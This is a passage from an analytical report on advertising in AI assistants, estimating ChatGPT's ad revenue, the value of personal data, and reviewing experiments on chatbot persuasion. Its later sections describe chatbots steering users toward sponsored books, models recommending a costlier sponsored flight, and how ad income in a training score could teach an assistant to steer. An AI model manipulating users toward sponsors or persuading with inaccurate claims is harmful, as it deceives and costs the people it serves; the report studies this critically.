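| Meta | Facebook and Instagram feeds | Activity on Meta's apps, past AI chats, advertisers' reports |
| Google | AI answers in search | Google's own records and advertisers' existing campaign data |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Advertisers' existing campaign data |
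| Amazon | Rufus | Searches and purchases on Amazon |

### Why a conversation blurs the line

On the web, contextual ads usually rely on less personal data than behavioral ads. An article about marathons reveals little about its readers, but a year of browsing can reveal illness, debt or a pregnancy.

A conversation with an assistant breaks that link. Someone might write that their knee still hurts after surgery, that they have $80 to spend until payday, and that they need shoes they can stand in all day for a job that starts on Monday. An ad company that relied on tracking would need records from several sites to learn all this. But an ad chosen from this message is contextual, so a European who had refused all personalization could still see it.

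OpenAI makes a similar point when it sells ads, writing in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that people tell ChatGPT what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and what constraints they face. Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) accurately describes the European ads as relying on the current topic and a few other signals, but that topic can be a large part of someone's life.

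The rule against ads near chats about personal health, mental health and politics protects users from some of this, and might keep ads away from the message about the knee. But it is hard for OpenAI to decide which chats are about health. WeightWatchers advertises in ChatGPT, and a request for low-calorie recipes can be about cooking, health or both. The rule also covers where ads appear, not which facts can influence them. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether a health problem mentioned in one chat could affect an ad in another.

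The distinction between using the current conversation and using a person's history becomes even less clear in long-running threads. OpenAI counts the whole current thread as context, and people can return to the same thread for months. A thread about marathon training could hold a record of someone's injuries, schedule and spending that is longer than many cookie histories, and all of it would count as the current conversation.

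ChatGPT's memory can also bring facts from earlier chats into today's conversation, where they could affect ads even if the user has personalized ads turned off. For example, ChatGPT may mention in today's answer that the user has flat feet, which it remembers from an earlier chat. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this. It lists personalized answers among the data it uses for people who have personalized ads turned on, which suggests that it doesn't use them to choose ads for everyone else.

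An assistant can also gather data by asking questions, which a web page can't do in the same way. Asking about someone's budget before recommending shoes helps the user, and the answer also makes the next ad easier to choose. A company that promised never to store a history could still profit from an assistant that asks more of these questions, and rules that restrict only tracking would not affect them.

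It still matters whether ads are based only on the current chat or also on past ones. A user who has just typed their budget knows that the company has it, but may have forgotten what they wrote months ago. With personalization off, a chat about debt can't affect the ads in a later chat about holidays. A company that doesn't use old conversations to choose ads also has one less reason to keep them, and if it deletes them, a data breach would expose less.

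Because conversations are detailed, a user's past data should add less to ad revenue there than on a general news site. In Laub and colleagues' data, sites with a narrow theme lost almost no revenue without tracking, and a question about shoes for flat feet is narrower than any site's theme. Past data would be worth more in conversations that don't point to an obvious product, such as a request to rewrite an email. OpenAI could measure the difference by turning personalization off for a random group of American users and comparing their ad revenue with that of other users, but it has not announced such a figure so far.

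## What AI companies earn from ads, subscriptions and business customers

OpenAI has not published the results of such a test, so the best guide to how much personal data adds to ChatGPT's ad revenue is an estimate that applies the premiums researchers found on websites to what the ads earn now. The estimated amount is small compared with OpenAI's present revenue, but it would be large if ads grew as fast as the company has told investors they will.

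### What ChatGPT's ads earn

ChatGPT's ads passed an annualized run rate of $100 million within six weeks of their launch (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*). A run rate scales up a short recent period to twelve months, so OpenAI was taking in about $8 million a month from these ads. OpenAI announced a rate of $1 billion at the end of August. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $3 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*).

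| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | $8 million |
| August 31 | $1 billion | $83 million |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | $167 million |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion | $250 million |

Advertisers spend heavily on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. If OpenAI extrapolated from Cyber Monday alone, its ads earned about $8.2 million that day, compared with $5.5 million on an ordinary day in November. The $2 billion figure is therefore safer.

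OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). So ads bring in about 4% of that, and nearly all the rest comes from subscriptions, business products and developers' use of its models.

In the spring, OpenAI told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The run rates above imply much less for 2026. Even if revenue grew in a straight line between the dates of those run rates and stayed at the Cyber Monday level through December, the year's total would be about $900 million, a little over a third of the target. That is close to an earlier, lower forecast. MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads* describes internal documents,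 written before the ads launched, that forecast $1 billion from free users in 2026 and nearly $25 billion by 2029.

Most of the growth has come from adding advertisers. OpenAI had just over 600 in March and 20,000 in late August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 by October. The run rate per advertiser fell from about $167,000 a year in March to $50,000 in August and at most $20,000 in October, so the newcomers are evidently much smaller firms. In Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment at Meta, small advertisers lost more than large ones when they couldn't use off-site data, so this shift probably makes purchase records more valuable to OpenAI.

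### An estimate of what personal data would add

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in total. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in about $1.70 per user. Revenue per person who sees ads is somewhat higher, because not every user sees them. A $20 monthly plan brings in $240 a year, as much as ads bring in from 144 users.

The table is based on the assumptions that all of ChatGPT's current ads are contextual and that personal data would raise their price by as much as it does on websites. It uses three premiums: 4%, from one media company's sales records; 54%, which is equivalent to the 35% loss when Chrome removed cookies; and 108%, from Google's 2019 experiment.

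| Tracking premium | Added ad revenue per year | Share of $50 billion total | Added per weekly user | $20 monthly plans that bring in as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $80 million | 0.2% | $0.07 | 330,000 |
| 54% | $1.1 billion | 2.2% | $0.90 | 4.5 million |
| 108% | $2.2 billion | 4.3% | $1.80 | 9 million |

The last column shows how many subscribers OpenAI would have to lose to cancel the gain. With a premium of 54%, the extra revenue would disappear if 4.5 million subscribers, fewer than one in 250 of its weekly users, left because they no longer trusted the company with their conversations.

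The first assumption is false, because OpenAI already personalizes some of its ads. If half of the ads use personal data and the premium is 54%, purely contextual ads would earn $1.57 billion and fully personalized ones would earn $2.43 billion. The $2 billion would then already include about $430 million from personalization, and personalizing the remaining ads would add another $430 million. The first $430 million matters as much as the second, because OpenAI would lose it by giving up personalization.

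The second assumption is probably too generous for past chats, because an advertiser learns more from a conversation than from a web page. But the data OpenAI gets from advertisers could be worth a good deal. The closest comparison is again Wernerfelt and colleagues' study of Meta, where learning from purchases was worth the equivalent of a 31% premium to the median advertiser. The same premium on ChatGPT's ads would be $620 million a year, or 1.2% of OpenAI's revenue. A reasonable range for now is therefore $80 million to $1.1 billion.

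OpenAI can also raise ad revenue without more data. Showing 10% more ads at the same price would add $200 million, whether people chatted longer or saw more ads in each conversation. Training ChatGPT to make each ad 10% more likely to produce a sale would add the same amount if advertisers paid in proportion. According to Babu, about 85% of users were eligible for ads in March, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. Part of that gap exists because many people don't open ChatGPT every day. Still, OpenAI could probably have gained more that spring by showing ads more often than by learning more about its users.

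### The same calculation for 2030

OpenAI's target of $100 billion in ad revenue is part of a forecast of $284 billion in total revenue, according to The Information's *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*. Ads would then supply 35% of revenue instead of 4%.

| Tracking premium | Added if the target assumes contextual ads | Share of $284 billion | Lost without personal data if the target assumes it | Share of $284 billion |
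|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4 billion | 1.4% | $3.8 billion | 1.4% |
| 54% | $54 billion | 19% | $35 billion | 12% |
| 108% | $108 billion | 38% | $52 billion | 18% |

The right-hand side is more realistic because OpenAI's forecast almost certainly assumes personalized ads. On that assumption, giving up personal data in 2030 would cost the company between 1% and 18% of its revenue.

Analysts disagree about whether the target is realistic. MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reports that New Street Research, a stock research firm, published a scenario in which OpenAI exceeds the target. TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) reports that Emarketer, a market research company, was much more doubtful.

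Battelle (2026), a historian of Google, makes the best argument against OpenAI's target in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*. Battelle estimates that ChatGPT's ads will earn half a billion dollars in their first full year, about three times what Google's search ads earned in theirs after adjusting for inflation. If that revenue then grew as fast as Google's did, OpenAI would still be $67 billion short of its target in the fifth year. Google and Facebook also started when digital ads took about 5% or 6% of marketing budgets, and they grew as more of that spending moved online. Digital ads now take more than 70%, so OpenAI has to win most of its ad revenue from companies that already have it.

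If ads earned $33 billion in 2030, as Battelle's comparison implies, a premium of 54% would make personal data worth about $12 billion a year. That is eleven times the present estimate, even though ad revenue would be two thirds below target.

### What search and social media suggest about the ceiling

Google took in nearly $295 billion from ads in 2025, and Meta about $196 billion. Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?* gives Meta's revenue per user as $57.03. Google doesn't publish a comparable user count, so the figure below is based on an assumed 4 billion users.

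| Service | Ad revenue per user per year | Users counted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2026 | $1.70 | 1.2 billion weekly |
| OpenAI's target for 2030 | $36 | 2.75 billion weekly |
| Meta, 2025 | $57 | People who use its apps on an average day |
| Google, 2025 | about $74 | 4 billion, assumed |

Meta's figure would be lower if it counted weekly users as OpenAI does. Mobile Dev Memo also reports that OpenAI forecasts that its revenue per user will rise from $3.50 to $60. Those numbers must refer to a smaller group, perhaps only the people who see ads, because $100 billion divided by $60 per person is about 1.7 billion people, not 2.75 billion.

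Annual ad revenue per user would have to grow more than 20 times to go from $1.70 to $36. Even a tracking premium of 108% would only about double it, so the remaining tenfold increase would have to come from elsewhere. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, a user has to see about 28 ads a year to bring in $1.70, and about 600 a year, or 12 a week, to bring in $36. Mobile Dev Memo expects that price to fall as OpenAI sells more ad space. At $20 per thousand, reaching $36 would take about 35 ads a week, which might drive people away.

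Google's search revenue suggests that ads based on what people say they want can support a very large business. Someone who searches for a plumber is worth money to plumbers whatever else Google knows about them. In the Chrome trial, Search lost at most 10% of its revenue when Google counted purchases without cookies. But Google's $74 includes revenue from YouTube and from ads on other companies' sites, and Google can use people's past searches, so this isn't evidence that such ads could support a very large business with no record of the user.

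Meta mostly shows ads to people who haven't asked for anything, so its revenue per user suggests how much a company can earn from user profiles if it also has hours of its users' attention in which to show ads.

Where OpenAI puts the ads will determine which of the two ChatGPT comes to resemble. In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 100 conversations are about something to buy. The user's history barely changes the value of an ad in those 10 but doubles it in the other 90.

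| Conversations | Earned per conversation from context alone | Total | Total with the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 about shopping | 10 cents | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| 90 about other things | half a cent | $0.45 | $0.90 |
| All 100 | | $1.45 | $1.95 |

The premium from using history is 5% if the company shows ads only in shopping conversations and 34% if it shows them everywhere. Nine tenths of the gain from history comes from conversations about emails, homework and recipes. If OpenAI shows ads in more of those conversations to reach its targets, it will have a stronger reason to keep records of its users.

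### Companies that refuse ads

Anthropic committed on February 4, 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising, and its Super Bowl commercials four days later targeted OpenAI's ads (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). The commitment costs Anthropic little. More than 80% of its revenue comes from business customers, and Emarketer forecasts that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

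If Claude's audience is about 15% the size of ChatGPT's everywhere, and its ads earned as much per user as ChatGPT's do, Anthropic would make about $300 million a year from ads. That would add less than 1% to its revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to its filing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Refusing ads may well bring in more than running them would, if it persuades businesses that Anthropic will treat their data with care.

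Anthropic could still decide to accept ad revenue. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. That duty allows its directors to turn down ad revenue but doesn't require them to.

Selling to businesses also creates conflicts of interest. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. For the first half of the year, that share would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, about as much as OpenAI might gain in a year from personal data at a 54% premium.

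Customers who pay by usage also spend more when the model does more work, whether or not that work is needed. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, according to *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). That would be nearly a fifth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of the year, so the story may be exaggerated. But businesses watch their bills, and they can switch to cheaper models more easily than most people can tell whether an ad influenced them.

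Perplexity, an AI search company, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and later gave up on ads. It may have stopped because ads damaged trust in its answers, or only because they earned too little. It had far fewer users than Google or ChatGPT, and a small audience attracts few advertisers.

### Subscriptions also reward data

A company that earns its money from subscriptions still has a reason to record what its users do. An assistant that remembers someone's job, family and writing style gives better answers, and a rival's assistant would have to learn these details from scratch. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, describes consumers' loyalty to AI products as behavioral rather than contractual. Subscribers can cancel in any month, so the company depends on their habit of using the product to keep them.

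Suppose 8% of subscribers to a $20 plan cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 12.5 months (1 divided by 0.08) and pays $250. If memory lowers cancellations to 6%, the average rises to 16.7 months and $333. The extra $83 per subscriber is about 50 times what ChatGPT's ads earn from a weekly user in a year. A company could therefore earn far more by keeping a record of a paying user than by showing that user ads. These cancellation rates are invented, and no company has published an experiment on how much memory reduces cancellations.

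Subscriptions and advertising need different data, however. To keep a subscriber, the assistant needs what that person has told it. It doesn't need a shop's record of what they bought last week, and nobody outside the company has to pay for what it learns. Users who can see and edit the assistant's memory can also judge whether it helps them. An ad business gains from purchase records that users never see and from information they would rather it didn't have.

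Longer use also has a different value under each kind of pricing.

| Source of revenue | What personal data is for | What an extra hour of use brings |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | Choosing ads and learning who buys | More ads to sell |
| Flat monthly plan | Answers that suit the user and make leaving costly | Higher computing costs, and no extra revenue unless the user stays longer |
| Payment by usage | Work that depends on the customer's own files | More revenue |

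A flat plan therefore gives a company reason to make people feel they need the assistant, but less reason to keep them talking. The company may even prefer a subscriber who pays every month and seldom logs in. An assistant could also try to persuade free users to upgrade, since one upgrade to a $20 plan is worth as much as showing a user ads for 144 years.

### Pressure from investors and computing costs

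OpenAI is preparing to list on the stock market and has to justify a valuation of $852 billion, Rijo reports. Its revenue pace did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and its latest quarter came in nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes. Ads are one of the few parts of the business known to be growing quickly. The $852 billion valuation is about 17 times OpenAI's annual revenue. If investors valued ad revenue at the same multiple, the $1.1 billion from a 54% premium would add about $18 billion to the company's value. That is about 2% of the valuation, the same as the premium's share of revenue, but executives who are about to sell shares may find $18 billion harder to ignore than $1.1 billion.

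Comparing revenue also understates the incentive to collect data. When better data raises the price of an ad that OpenAI was going to show anyway, most of the extra money is profit, whereas new subscribers and business customers add computing costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was about 10% in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan. At that margin, a company would need $11 billion of ordinary sales to make as much profit as $1.1 billion of nearly costless ad revenue. This somewhat overstates the gap, because an additional sale usually earns more profit than the average one, but personal data must still matter more to OpenAI's profits than its 2% share of revenue suggests.

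Computing is by far the larger problem, and user data can do little to solve it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, while the company has $131 billion on hand. A company with bills of this size needs very large new sources of revenue. OpenAI's ads could become one by 2030, but at present a premium from tracking of either 4% or 108% would make little difference.

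The need for money can also push companies away from ads. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* suggests that if investors reward Anthropic, its rivals may put business products ahead of keeping consumers engaged. A shortage of computing power adds to this pressure. A company earns $1.70 a year in ad revenue from the chips that answer one free user's questions. If it could rent those chips to a business for more, it would lose money by encouraging that user to chat longer.

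## Experiments on persuasion and paid recommendations in AI conversations

A more persuasive assistant could earn more from each ad without longer chats or much extra computing. OpenAI says separate systems write ChatGPT's answers and choose its ads. However, researchers have built assistants that promote products within their answers, and have measured how people respond.

### Steering people toward sponsored books

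In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalog of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Some used a search engine, and others chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

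The last column of the table shows how well people spotted the promotion, measured as the share of the books they named as promoted that actually were promoted. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
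| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat made little difference, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them.

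The labels and warning lowered that share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that labels don't work, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points. Still, more than half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which presents a set of test cases that vary where an ad appears in an answer, describes the effects of disclosure as little studied.

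A "Sponsored" label on one book may do little because much of the persuasion concerned the other four, and the label doesn't reveal that the chatbot undersold them. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each unsponsored one, and they often added caveats to the unsponsored ones. Conversations with more of these caveats ended more often in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics.

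After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, because people who had been persuaded to pick a book valued it as much as people who had chosen freely. But the average book in the catalog cost $7.40, and about two thirds of participants still took the dollar. They can't have cared much which book they got, and that makes people easy to steer. Someone spending $80 of their own money on shoes for a painful knee would probably resist more.

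The similar rates also suggest that persuasion changed which book people wanted without making more of them want a book. If so, the sponsor's gain was a loss for other publishers. A platform can still profit, because each publisher has reason to pay to keep the chatbot from steering readers toward a rival.

### When the sponsored product is worse for the user

Random sponsorship removes the conflict between the user's interests and the advertiser's. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with that conflict present. The researchers asked 23 models to recommend flights, with an instruction that encouraged but didn't require them to favor certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise similar one. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Gemini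 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

No real customers took part, so these rates measure how often models followed a commercial hint, not how many people would have bought the ticket. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a developer could train a model to refuse such hints or to follow them more often. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users whose requests suggested they were well off and 49% of those whose requests suggested they were poor, without needing a stored profile.

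*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats part of this test and finds that a short request for a comparison table cuts sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But the request only helps people who think to make it, and it might work less well if a company trained its model to promote sponsors instead of just instructing it to.

Earlier work suggests that people dislike ads in answers when they know about them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a prototype chatbot with 179 people. About half missed the ads even when they were labeled, and disclosure lowered trust. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025, of whom 31 called ads in AI responses unacceptable and two called them acceptable. However, surveys are a poor guide to what people will tolerate, and OpenAI has since built a growing ad business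 in ChatGPT, although its ads appear below the answer. *GEM-Bench* (2025) uses a language model instead of human participants to estimate how much users would trust an answer and whether they would click.

### What people do after a real recommendation

Field data show much smaller effects than the book experiment. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, used records from people who had agreed to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They compared what people did in the week after an assistant recommended a brand with what the same people did in earlier weeks. The results below cover only people who had shown no recent interest in the brand.

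| Within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Increase | Increase after a neutral mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Visited the brand's site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Visited its page at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |

Nobody had paid for these recommendations. People who ask for a running watch are about to look at running watches anyway, so Iannelli and Ai also checked similar brands that the same answers didn't name. Visits to those brands' sites rose by only 0.3 points. The recommendation itself therefore probably had an effect, but this isn't certain, because someone already leaning toward Garmin may phrase the question in a way that leads the assistant to name Garmin. The data also don't include purchases, and Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, a company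 that analyzes how assistants affect shopping.

An increase of 2.4 points means 24 extra visits to the brand's site per thousand recommendations, which would be worth roughly $96 at $4 a click, in the middle of OpenAI's suggested range. A thousand neutral mentions would bring 11 extra visits, worth $44. If the gap is causal, turning a thousand neutral mentions into recommendations would be worth about $52, close to the $60 that OpenAI charged for a thousand ad views at launch. An assistant company could earn a good deal by selling its recommendations, even though about 98 of every 100 produced no extra visit.

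### Does persuasion need a profile?

The best-known evidence that personal data make AI more persuasive has recently weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions with either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these details had 81% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position than people who debated a human without them. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

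Measuring what the personal details add requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported that this difference was significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The details raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase, so the experiment is consistent with a large benefit from personal data and also with none.

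A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit from personalization. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. To personalize the conversation, the researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine demographic and political details as well.

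They also tested training for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. The table compares the methods, using baselines from Hackenburg and colleagues' final text.

| Method | Effect without it | Added by it | Relative gain |
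|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 8.5 points | 0.43 points | 5% |
| Instruction to use many facts | 8.3 points | 2.3 points | 27% |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points | 32% |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.63 points | 6% |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that prompting and training matter more for persuasion than personalization does. This is clearly true of the instruction to use facts and of the open models, but in the leading commercial models the reward model added only slightly more persuasiveness than personal data did.

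The 6% probably understates what a developer could achieve, because the reward model could only choose among replies the chatbot had already written. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, and nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI was aiming for this. A company that deliberately trained a model to persuade could plausibly gain more.

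The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive conditions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. A company selling products could face returns and lawsuits over false claims.

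Smaller studies of personalization disagree:

- In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals based on the wrong personal details did worse than generic ones.
- In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people scoring high on openness said they were more likely to buy after ads written for that trait (4.14 against 3.69). For neuroticism, the matched ads scored lower (3.77 against 4.15), though that difference could easily be chance.
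- *Triggering the Personalization Backfire Effect* reports that ads using a person's name and history did no significantly better than ads using only their location, and did worse when people had been made to think about privacy.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, defended an earlier study that had found no benefit from demographic tailoring, but they agreed that tailoring might help with better models. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had personalized its messages. None of these experiments gave a model months of a user's conversations, which ChatGPT may hold for regular users.

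Even the "unpersonalized" chatbots in these experiments could read what people typed to them. Someone who explains their objection to a policy tells the chatbot what to argue against. As with contextual ads, the conversation supplies much of the information a profile would.

### Returns to data and returns to persuasion

Advertisers can use personal data to choose words that will persuade a particular person, or to find people who might want the product. These experiments test the first use, but most ad targeting is the second, so weak results here don't imply that personal data is little help in finding interested people.

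Suppose an assistant company shows a shoe ad to 1,000 people. A tenth of them are interested in shoes, 5% of those buy because of the ad, and the shop pays $40 per sale. The company earns

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × $40 = $200

The company earns $400 if either better data double the share of viewers who are interested or the assistant becomes twice as persuasive. If both happen, the company earns $800.

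Now suppose the company shows the ad only to people who have just asked about shoes, so nearly everyone is interested. Data about their past can add little, but a more persuasive assistant could still double the number who buy. The tracking premium is therefore likely to be smallest in the conversations where persuasion could earn the most. Even if a law or a promise stopped the company from keeping profiles, it would still have an incentive to make its assistant more persuasive.

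To train a model to sell, however, a company has to know which conversations ended in a sale. For that it needs advertisers' purchase reports, or at least clicks, but not who the buyers were or what else they did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on fewer than 60,000 conversations, which is very few for a service with more than a billion weekly users. Restricting purchase reports would therefore make training for sales harder, while limits on browsing histories would hardly affect it.

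### Opinions, signatures and money

Advertisers pay for purchases, and the methods that change opinions best may not sell best. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real petitions and the groups behind them. In the second of two experiments, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the conditions that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting people to sign. Of eight strategies, using many facts changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

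The ranking in the table above may therefore not hold for sales. The strategies also differed much less in their effect on signing than on opinions, so a company might gain more by getting people into the conversation than by perfecting the sales pitch. The effects on behavior were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If shopping works the same way, persuasion will be most profitable among people who already like the product, and a company could use personal data to find them.

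Cost also matters. The conversations in the first experiment raised petition signing, which is free, by 12.8 points, but they raised donations by only 8 pence per person, from bonus money the researchers had supplied.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The conversations took place in writing, which favors AI because it can produce long replies almost instantly. In separate tests on political opinions, AI beat elite debaters, but its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Companies that sell by text chat can use this speed, but people who ask an assistant about shoes may not stay for a ten-minute sales conversation. The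 participants in all these experiments were paid to take part.

### How ad income could train an assistant to steer

Nobody would have to tell an assistant to promote sponsors. Developers train assistants partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a company included ad income in the score:

score = user rating + weight × expected ad income

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant about shoes for flat feet. One answer compares three pairs evenly. Users rate it 8.0 out of 10, and 1% click a sponsored link worth $4 per click, so it earns an average of 4 cents. Another answer praises the sponsor's pair and adds caveats about the others. Users rate it 7.9, and 2% click, so it earns an average of 8 cents. If the company's training score counts each cent as more than 0.025 rating points, the second answer scores higher. Over many such comparisons, the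 model would learn to steer users toward sponsored products.

User ratings may offer little protection against steering. In the book experiment, people who chatted with the persuasive bots were more satisfied than people who used the search engine, and most noticed no bias. If users give both a steering answer and a neutral one 8.0, any positive weight on ad income favors the steering answer. A company might also give ad income weight unintentionally, by testing two versions of its assistant and keeping the one that brings in more revenue without asking why.

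The kind of payment affects what the model learns. Payment per view rewards longer chats with more room for ads, payment per click rewards answers that make people curious, and payment per purchase rewards closing the sale. A warning that a shoe runs narrow may save a user from a bad purchase, but it costs the company money if advertisers pay per purchase. ChatGPT's outcome-based campaigns target likely buyers, but OpenAI has not said that it uses their results to train the model that writes answers.

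Meta has already used clicks to train a model that suggests new ad wordings to advertisers. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They took past ads that differed only in their text, trained a reward model to predict which text would get more clicks, then trained the writing model to score well on it. In a ten-week randomized test with 34,849 American advertisers, the new model raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%, compared with a model trained to imitate good ads.

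This is the best field evidence that training on commercial results works, though the size of the gain is uncertain (p = 0.03). The same gain on ChatGPT's ads would be worth about $134 million a year at the $2 billion run rate, if prices per click stayed the same. The advertisers chose which texts to use, and readers knew they were looking at ads. People may trust an assistant's answers more than ads, so training those answers on commercial results could have a larger effect.

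*LLM-Auction* (2025) proposes doing this. Its model receives the user's question and profile, the available ads and the advertisers' bids, and learns to write answers that score well on a mix of advertiser value and user experience.

### An auction inside the answer

An ad below an answer can use an ordinary auction because there is a fixed space to sell. A sentence inside an answer has no fixed space, so researchers have proposed selling influence over the text. In the design in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), the assistant writes its answer in segments and holds a new auction before each one:

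1. Each advertiser submits a short ad text and a bid.
2. The auction turns the bids into probabilities, one for each advertiser and one for using no ad.
3. The system draws one option at random, using those probabilities.
4. The model writes the next segment with the chosen ad text in front of it, or with no ad text.
5. Each advertiser pays an amount that depends on the bids, and the process starts again for the next segment.

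In symbols, the chance of any particular text *y* as the next segment is

P(y) = q₀ P(y | no ad) + q₁ P(y | ad 1) + … + qₙ P(y | ad n)

where *q₁* is the probability that the first advertiser's text shapes the segment, and every term also depends on the user's question and the answer so far. The aim is to earn money while staying close to what the model would have written without bids.

The payments matter because advertisers might otherwise bid less than an ad is worth to them. Auction theory has a standard solution, which charges for each increase in probability at the lowest bid that would have won it. Suppose a shoe shop has a 10% chance of shaping a segment even if it bids nothing, because its ad suits the question. A bid of 2 cents raises the chance to 30%, and a bid of 4 cents raises it to 45%. If the shop bids 5 cents, it pays

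0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.0 cent

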